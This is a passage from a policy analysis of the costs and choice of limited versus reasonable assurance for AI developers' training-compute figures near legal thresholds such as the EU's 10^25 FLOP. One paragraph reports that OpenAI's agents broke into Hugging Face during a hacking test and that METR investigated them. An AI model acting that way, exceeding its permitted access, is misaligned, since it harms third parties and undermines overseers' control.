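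Keeping the evidence is relatively cheap. A checkpoint from which the developer can resume training needs about 14 bytes per parameter, so one checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model is 1.4 terabytes. Storing fifty of them would cost about $17,000 a year, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| | Limited, first time | Reasonable, first time | Reasonable, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
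| Verifier's fee | $100,000 | $400,000 | $344,000 |
| Developer's staff | $24,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| System for labelling jobs | – | $100,000 | – |
| Storage for one year | – | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Total | $124,000 | $613,000 | $457,000 |

A developer that already keeps good records would have lower costs in the middle column. It might want the labelling system anyway, to see which teams are using its chips, and then it would be unfair to count the whole $100,000 as a cost of assurance.

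Technical checks would add to the cost. Repeating one 51-minute interval of the training run on 8,000 chips takes 6,800 chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, an assumed rental price for Nvidia's H100, this costs $13,600 to $20,400. A verifier could easily afford two or three such intervals. A zero-knowledge proof of the entire pre-training run is unaffordable. If it took 1,000 times as much computation as the run itself, as in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, it would cost $13 billion to $19 billion.

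### Compared with the cost of the training run

An H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million to $21 million at the same assumed price. The fee for reasonable assurance is 2% to 3% of this amount, and for limited assurance it is less than 1%. If the developer's own costs are included, a first reasonable assurance engagement costs 3% to 4.5% of the same amount.

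The next table applies the same two fees to runs of different sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the chips | Limited, $100,000 | Reasonable, $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4–2.1 million | 5–7% | 19–28% |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6–7.0 million | 1.4–2.2% | 6–9% |
| 10^25 | $14–21 million | 0.5–0.7% | 1.9–2.8% |
| 10^26 | $140–211 million | 0.05–0.07% | 0.2–0.3% |

The fee would rise somewhat with the size of the run, because larger developers have more clusters and jobs. But it would be unlikely to rise tenfold from a 10^25 FLOP run to a 10^26 FLOP run, since a verifier can use software to sort job records, and a job on 80,000 chips needs no more entries in those records than one on 8,000.

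The percentages in the table probably overstate the burden on a developer, because they leave out costs other than chip rental for the counted training, such as researchers, data, failed experiments and evaluations. In the running example, the developer used 10.8 million chip-hours in total, worth $22 million to $32 million, and the fee for reasonable assurance is 1.2% to 1.9% of that.

The cost of assurance is likely to grow over time as a share of the training run's cost. The legal threshold is a fixed number of operations, and each new generation of chips tends to perform them more cheaply. If the price of 10^25 operations fell to $5 million while verifiers charged the same, reasonable assurance would cost 8% as much as the run. Verifiers might become faster, particularly if developers adopted a common format for job records, but it is too early to assume they will.

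### What AI investigations have cost

Real investigations of AI companies offer only a rough check on these estimates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for access to an AI model. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

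METR's $400,000 happens to match the estimate for a reasonable engagement, but it is the value of the computing METR used and excludes staff costs, whereas the estimate is almost all staff time. METR also had to work out what a large number of agents had done and why, which takes far more interpretation than a compute verifier's task of reconciling chip-hours with jobs. A verifier that used an AI model to read millions of lines of logs would also have to pay for credits, which the estimate above doesn't include.

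Stan notes that METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the funding and the main tool. A verifier of a compute claim could accept chip time from the developer to repeat part of a training run, but it should disclose this in its report and include the value of the chip time in the engagement cost it gives users.

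Staffing budgets are another possible check on an hourly rate of $400. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, or about $930,000 per person, with no period given. If each person worked 1,800 hours a year, that would be about $260 an hour over two years, or about $520 over one. The $400 rate lies between the two, but AVERI's budget may include much besides salaries, and an advocacy institute doesn't have the insurance costs or profit margin of an audit firm.

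### Do these costs weigh most on small developers?

Many of the hours in the estimate don't depend on the developer's size. A verifier has to settle the counting rules and learn how the job records work whether the client has 50 employees or 5,000. Large companies can more easily afford this fixed cost, so an assurance requirement could give established developers an advantage over smaller rivals.

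David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a broader version of this argument on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP because the leading models use around 10^27 and the rules would apply to developers of much less capable systems. He expected companies with more money to absorb the costs more easily. The article gives no cost figures, and he was objecting to AI safety rules in general. Checking a compute figure would probably be one of the cheaper duties.

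Evidence from emissions reporting suggests that small companies pay more relative to their size. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC expected smaller reporting companies to spend $490,000 on the whole rule in the first year, 77% of the $640,000 it expected other companies to spend. This was despite the smaller companies' exemption from disclosing Scope 3 emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its own emissions reporting programme would cost no more than 0.1% of sales for most sectors, but up to 0.5% on average for small entities.

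The SEC also estimates that reasonable assurance would cost smaller companies slightly more relative to their ordinary audit fees, at 7.6% for an accelerated filer and 6.3% for a large accelerated filer. Small companies also rarely choose to buy assurance. In the 2024 data the SEC analysed, 19% of listed companies reported external assurance on environmental information, and more than 91% of those were large accelerated filers.

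The main reply is that a compute threshold already excludes most small developers. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP requires chips that would rent for at least $14 million at the prices assumed here. For a company that can afford that, an additional 2% to 3% is unlikely to decide whether it trains the model. A small developer that trains with 10^22 FLOP is far below the threshold, so it has no borderline figure to check.

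This reply works well for developers above the threshold but is less convincing for those below it, whose claims most need to be tested for completeness. If a law required reasonable assurance from everyone who reported less than 10^25 FLOP, a developer with a 10^24 FLOP run would pay a fee of at least a fifth of its chip costs to prove that it was exempt. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring assurance only near the threshold. At 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the lowest figure that still reaches the threshold when a 30% margin is added, the fee is 2.5% to 3.7% of the chip costs.

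Another option is to exempt companies with low revenue, as legislators have done elsewhere. California applies some of its AI duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's 2026 simplification removed about 80% of companies from its sustainability reporting rules, according to the SEC. For compute, this exemption could miss well-funded new companies that train very large models before they have any revenue.

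Some developers also receive their computing power as a grant or in exchange for shares. A university group might train a model on a public supercomputer that would cost $15 million to rent, but have only $1 million in cash for everything else. Reasonable assurance would then take 40% of its cash, despite being less than 3% of the value of the run. The organisation that provides the chips could pay for the engagement, or lower its cost by supplying usage records in a form the verifier can use directly.

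Companies that modify other developers' models have the strongest case against a fixed fee. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk can be as low as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company close to that limit would pay an amount equal to 6% to 9% of its chip costs for reasonable assurance. It might also have to pay for evidence about the original model, because those records belong to the original developer.

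## Choosing the level for a figure close to a legal threshold

The developer in the running example could pay about $100,000 for limited assurance on its figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $400,000 for reasonable assurance. Whether the extra $300,000 is worth it depends mainly on how close the figure is to the threshold and how much harm a wrong classification would do. The steps below use the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a US state law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figures would be ten times as large.

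### Can the model reach the threshold at all?

The first step is to calculate a ceiling by multiplying all the chip-hours the developer had access to by the chips' peak speed. If the result is below 10^25 operations, the developer's own computing is below the threshold, whatever the utilisation was. An H100 at its full 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a developer with fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours is below the threshold. If the developer could have used the 8-bit format, the limit is 1.4 million.

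*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, makes a claim of this kind. The larger model used about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200, and the report estimates its compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even at peak speed, those chips would have performed 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold.

The same report shows why a ceiling is safer than an assumed utilisation. Its estimate for the larger model uses rates measured for each training stage of the smaller one, and is about 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. One long stage ran at 85% of peak, well above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical, so a verifier would want to see how the developer measured it. The factor of 2.2 makes no difference for *Thomson*, but if a developer calculated 5 × 10^24 with a flat 30% and was too low by the same factor, its true figure would be 1.1 × 10^25.

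If a developer passes this test, limited assurance is enough, provided the verifier confirms the total chip-hours with someone outside the company and asks about existing models and bought synthetic data. The developer in the running example doesn't pass, because its 10.8 million chip-hours give a ceiling of 3.8 × 10^25.

### Measuring the distance to the threshold

If a reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the Commission's 30% margin means the correct figure could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give no probability for the margin, so estimating the chance that the correct figure is above the threshold requires an assumption.

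Suppose the correct figure falls within 30% of the reported one 95% of the time, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation is then 30% / 1.96, or about 15% of the reported figure. For a reported figure of 9 × 10^24, the standard deviation is 1.38 × 10^24. The threshold of 10^25 is 0.73 standard deviations higher, so there is a 23% chance that the correct figure is above it. The chance is 5% for a reported figure of 8 × 10^24 and 0.26% for 7 × 10^24.

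The assumption has little effect close to the threshold but a large effect further away. If the correct figure falls within the margin only about two-thirds of the time, the chance that it exceeds the threshold rises from 23% to 36% for a reported figure of 9 × 10^24, but thirtyfold, to nearly 8%, for one of 7 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of the same model's compute can differ by up to a factor of two, which gives some reason to think the looser assumption is more realistic.

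The band also covers only estimation errors, not omissions, which always make the reported total too low. If a developer left out a fifth of the correct total, and the correct figure for the rest was 30% higher than its estimate, any reported total above about 6.2 × 10^24 could mean that the correct total is above the threshold. A verifier should therefore use this lower limit until the developer has explicitly accounted for its reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

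Reports above the threshold need less attention. If a developer reports 1.1 × 10^25, there is a 28% chance that the correct figure is below 10^25, but that error would mainly harm the developer, which would have taken on duties it didn't owe.

### When is the higher level worth its price?

Reasonable assurance is worth paying for when

chance of being above × gain in detection × harm of a miss > extra cost

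The gain in detection is how much more likely a reasonable assurance engagement is than a limited one to find that a model is above the threshold when it is. Suppose a limited engagement finds this 40% of the time and a reasonable one 70%, a gain of 0.3. If the reasonable engagement adds $300,000 in fees, it is worth the extra fees only if the harm from a miss exceeds $1 million divided by the probability that the model is above the threshold.

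| Reported FLOP | Room below the threshold, as a share of the report | Chance of being above | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 5% | 37% | $2.7 million |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 11% | 23% | $4.3 million |
| 8.5 × 10^24 | 18% | 12% | $8 million |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 25% | 5% | $20 million |
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 30% | 2.6% | $39 million |
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 43% | 0.26% | $390 million |

The break-even harm at 9 × 10^24 is fairly stable. It would fall to $2.1 million if the gain were 0.6 because limited assurance depends heavily on asking the right person about the omissions. It rises to $7 million if the client also counts the developer's own extra costs. The break-even harm at 7 × 10^24 is much less reliable, since it drops from $390 million to $13 million with the looser reading of the 30% margin.

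The gain also depends on the kind of error. Searching the job records can reveal an omitted training run, but the verifier needs better data to correct a utilisation estimate that was honest but slightly too low.

A developer and a regulator will put different values on the harm. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the Commission would discover the error, and expects a fine of $20 million if it did. The expected fine is $4 million, slightly below the break-even harm at 9 × 10^24 and far below it at 8 × 10^24. The main economic argument for a legal requirement is that the developer doesn't bear the harm to the public from a model that nobody evaluated properly, so it will tend to buy too little assurance if it can choose.

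### When better measurement has to come first

A figure of 9.5 × 10^24 has the lowest break-even harm in the table, but it is also where reasonable assurance helps least. The figure is only 5% below the threshold, and the permitted error margin is six times that. Even after confirming that the developer had followed the Commission's rules and counted everything, a verifier might still not know which side of the threshold the model was on.

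The choice of formula alone can change the figure by that much. For Llama 3.1 405B, the detailed calculation gave about 7% more than the short formula, and an increase of 7% would take 9.5 × 10^24 past the threshold. The developer has to narrow the margin until the whole range is under 10^25 before the verifier can give a clean opinion on the claim to be below the threshold. The margin can be no more than 11% for a figure of 9 × 10^24, and no more than 5% for 9.5 × 10^24.

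In practice the margin has to be smaller still, because estimation errors and undetected omissions must together fit between the reported figure and the threshold. With a margin of 5%, a report of 9 × 10^24 could be 0.45 × 10^24 too low without any mistake. That leaves 0.55 × 10^24 for omissions, less than the 0.7 × 10^24 the verifier used earlier to plan its tests.

The developer can narrow the margin by measuring utilisation separately for each stage and by using a profiler, software that counts the operations a model performs. It also has to record small activities. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers needn't track a technique in detail if it falls below a 20% significance threshold. This is sensible for a model at 10^24 operations, but in the running example it could mean that the developer doesn't track the reinforcement learning that helped take the model over the legal threshold.

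Verifiers will still be unable to settle some disputes. Erben and colleagues point out that driver settings, compilers and chip instruction sets all affect the count, so both methods only approximate it. If the reported figure is 9.9 × 10^24, 1% below the 10^25 threshold, a verifier should give no opinion on the classification.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing estimates with a direct count. A secure processor attached to each chip would record how many operations went into every intermediate result and pass the number on as a "receipt". Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers that training started from, would give the total for the finished model. Model outputs would also carry receipts, which might cover synthetic data. The method needs new hardware and careful rules against double counting, so it cannot help a developer that has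 to report this year.

### Reasonable assurance inside the band

The best argument for requiring reasonable assurance inside the band is that a small omission there changes the developer's legal duties, and developers there have the most to gain from one. Limited assurance relies on the developer's own answers about such omissions. Requiring the higher level only inside the band also spares small developers the cost when their figures are far below the threshold.

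A requirement of this kind would create a second threshold at 7.7 × 10^24. A developer at 7.8 × 10^24 might be tempted to report 7.6 × 10^24 to avoid the engagement. The temptation would be weaker than at 10^25, because the developer would avoid only a single fee rather than continuing duties. Random checks just below the band would weaken it further.

An opinion inside the band can also go out of date quickly, because later training by the same developer counts too. If the correct total at release were 9.0 × 10^24 and each quarterly update added 0.4 × 10^24, the model would cross the threshold with the third update. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change. For a compute claim, the contract could require a new check once further training has used half the gap between the total and the threshold.

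### Limited assurance for everyone

Limited assurance is easier to justify as a rule for all developers than for any single developer. It makes each developer write down what it counted, and a few questions can reveal an unintentional omission. It also costs a quarter as much as reasonable assurance, so a fixed budget covers four times as many models.

Suppose 40 developers report figures between 10^24 and 10^25, and five of their models are actually above the threshold. With $4 million, a regulator could pay for limited assurance on all 40 reports. At the 40% detection rate assumed above, it would expect to find two of the five. The same money would pay for reasonable assurance on ten reports. If the regulator picks the ten at random, it would expect to find 0.9 of the five. If it picks the ten with the highest figures, and these include four of the five, it would expect to find 2.8.

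Limited assurance for everyone is the better choice only when nobody knows which figures are close to the threshold. The Commission doesn't currently know, but requiring companies to file their compute figures each year would cost very little and let it concentrate on the figures close to the threshold.

### Different levels for different parts

A verifier can also give separate conclusions on different parts of a figure, as California plans to do by requiring reasonable assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions but only limited assurance for Scope 3. A developer might propose reasonable assurance for pre-training, which has the best records, and limited assurance for everything else. If the verifier then skips reconciling chip time and does only half the tracing of the model and its data, the work takes 360 fewer hours and the client saves $144,000.

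In the running example, this would produce a strong opinion about the part of the figure that was right and a weak one about the part that was missing. The claim that the total is below the threshold depends on both parts, so the developer could present it with limited assurance at most.

The design works when the less-tested part is too small to push the total over the threshold. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, and its cloud provider confirms that the developer had only 0.4 million other H100-hours. At 60% utilisation, those hours could add 0.85 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit format or 1.7 × 10^24 in 8-bit. The total stays below 10^25 either way, so limited assurance is enough for how the developer used those hours, provided the verifier has reasonable assurance on the pre-training figure and the total chip-hours.

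### Limited assurance first, with a rule for going further

In an escalation design, the verifier starts with a limited engagement and moves to a reasonable one if the results warrant it. If escalating means repeating 50 hours of work, the full engagement costs $420,000 instead of $400,000. Starting with a limited engagement is still cheaper on average unless more than about 94% of engagements escalate.

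Under this design, a verifier who misses the warning signs will never escalate. The trigger should therefore be a number rather than a suspicion, and a good one is the amount of chip time the developer can't document as excluded work. If that time could have produced enough operations to raise the reported total to the threshold, the verifier moves to reasonable assurance, however convincing the manager's explanation is.

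A reported figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP leaves room for only 0.7 million more H100-hours, at 40% utilisation, before the developer reaches the 10^25 threshold. The developer in the example had 4.5 million hours outside pre-training, so it would move to reasonable assurance as soon as the verifier saw all the cloud bills. Most developers that close to the threshold probably would too, so they may as well start with reasonable assurance. A figure of 5 × 10^24 leaves room for 3.5 million hours, and many developers would never have to move beyond limited assurance.

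The contract should price both stages at the outset, since ISO requires a new engagement for a change of assurance level. It should also bar the developer from ending the work after the trigger and publishing a limited assurance conclusion, because a developer with something to hide could otherwise decline the second stage.

### Declaring the model above the threshold

A developer in the band can spend its money on meeting the duties instead of proving that it is exempt. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside assessment of an AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. Reasonable assurance on the compute figure costs an amount in the same range, but the developer learns nothing from it about whether its model is dangerous. But outside assessment is only part of the cost of compliance, and the duties continue as long as the model is in use.

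A developer can't move its model into the higher category just by saying so, because the classification depends on the model's capabilities or on a Commission decision. But the guidelines allow developers of models outside that category to voluntarily sign and carry out the systemic-risk commitments in the EU's code of practice. A developer planning updates that will probably take its model over the threshold should notify the Commission now, because the duty to notify applies once the developer can reasonably foresee crossing it.

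If the corrected figure is slightly above 10^25, the developer can also contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise. Leading models are at around 10^27, so a model at 1.02 × 10^25 has used about 1% of their compute, which should help the developer's case. The developer bears the burden of proof and must notify the Commission again if the facts behind a favourable decision change substantially.

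This is often the most sensible option for a developer whose figure is less than 5% below the threshold. It is least attractive to a small company that releases an open-source model, because the company would lose its exemption from some documentation duties if the Commission classed the model as one with systemic risk.

### Checks by the regulator

The regulator can check a figure itself. It has no client to please, can demand documents, and can check developers that would never have hired a verifier. A developer also can't know in advance whether its figure will be checked.

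Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Companies that build on a model can also file a complaint with the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission says it may send more requests for information to developers outside the code of practice, which gives it another group to check first. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, so a developer unsure how to count abandoned runs can ask before the answer affects its classification.

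The obstacle is that the AI Office's small evaluation unit can't reconcile millions of chip-hours for every developer in the band. It could do so for two or three a year and rely on verifiers for the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in California's SB 53, under which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies can verify the claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical mechanism for checking reported compute, so a regulator would have to develop its methods while working on its first cases.

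### How the AI Assurance Levels compare

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can say about compute | Cost | Nearest accounting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Repeats the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Limited |
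| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Has seen records of how the company allocated its compute | $1 million or more | Between limited and reasonable |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has found no undisclosed major training run | Several million dollars a year | Reasonable |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Has ruled out even fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | None |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

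AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in that the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and the sample conclusion is negative ("we found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks). But an AAL-1 auditor also tests the system directly, whereas a verifier giving limited assurance on a carbon report may do little direct testing. ISAE 3410 does require that verifier to keep investigating once they suspect a material misstatement, while AAL-1 mainly describes the auditor's time and access.

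AAL-2 resembles reasonable assurance in that the auditor draws mostly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests, and states a positive conclusion. But it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor and that the sampled areas are representative. A verifier giving reasonable assurance on a compute claim can't assume either, because deliberate misstatements count and a missing training run is by definition outside the sample.

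AAL-3 is the best match for a compute claim. Its sample conclusion includes the statement "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which is almost exactly what a user wants to know. But AAL-3 also requires much that a compute verifier doesn't need, such as continuous monitoring and research into the model's inner workings. Someone other than the audited company must also fund the audit, which is a stricter rule than under limited or reasonable assurance.

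A higher AAL means a wider audit as well as a more reliable one, whereas an accountant can give reasonable assurance on a single number. That narrow scope is why the estimate in the running example is $400,000 rather than several million. If a contract for a compute claim asks for "AAL-2" as though it meant reasonable assurance, the client may pay more and still not learn whether the developer left out a training run.

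If Brundage and colleagues are right that auditors can't yet find undisclosed training runs at a company that owns its data centres, a verifier can't give reasonable assurance that such a company's compute figure is complete, however much the client is willing to pay. The client would then have to choose between accepting limited assurance, declaring the model above the threshold and waiting for better tools.

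### Is compute worth checking this carefully?

Critics can object that training compute measures risk too poorly to justify an expensive check. Ansari doubts that the threshold separates risky systems from safe ones, and notes that it stays fixed while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months.

Erben and colleagues supply some of the strongest evidence for the objection, although they support thresholds. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks reasonably well, but not performance on a particular task. A small amount of extra training can also improve a model noticeably. One fine-tuning step for the language model Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues think such techniques can improve specific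 capabilities much more, including ones that matter for systemic risk. A verifier could miss this step and the compute figure would barely change.

They still prefer compute because it is the best measure available before a model is released. Developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it singles out well-funded companies. They found the alternatives worse on these points.

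The objection affects the break-even calculation by changing the expected harm of a miss. Suppose a regulator thinks that a model just above the threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage that the extra duties would prevent. The expected harm of a miss is then $1 million, and reasonable assurance isn't worth its price at any distance from the threshold in the table. If the regulator puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 million, and reasonable assurance is worth buying for figures from about 8.5 × 10^24 upwards. People who disagree about assurance for compute claims may be disagreeing about this probability, for which there is no good evidence.

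A model trained with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.98 × 10^25, which favours the lower estimate. But if developers learn that nobody notices when they omit 10% of their compute, they may omit 20% next, and larger models will gradually escape the threshold too. A few thorough checks near the threshold can prevent that, even if most of the models checked are harmless.

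The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold because of its capabilities. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had given lower priority to working out the criteria for these designations. Until it sets them, much depends on the compute figure, even though it is an imperfect measure.

Before paying for a precise answer, a developer should also consider whether the threshold will move. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could be tied to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. With the largest runs near 10^27, the threshold would be about 10^26, and a model at 9 × 10^24 would pass the ceiling test or come close. A developer that expects a change could first pay for job labels and cloud confirmations, which it can reuse at any threshold, and leave the more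 expensive tests until the verifier needs them.
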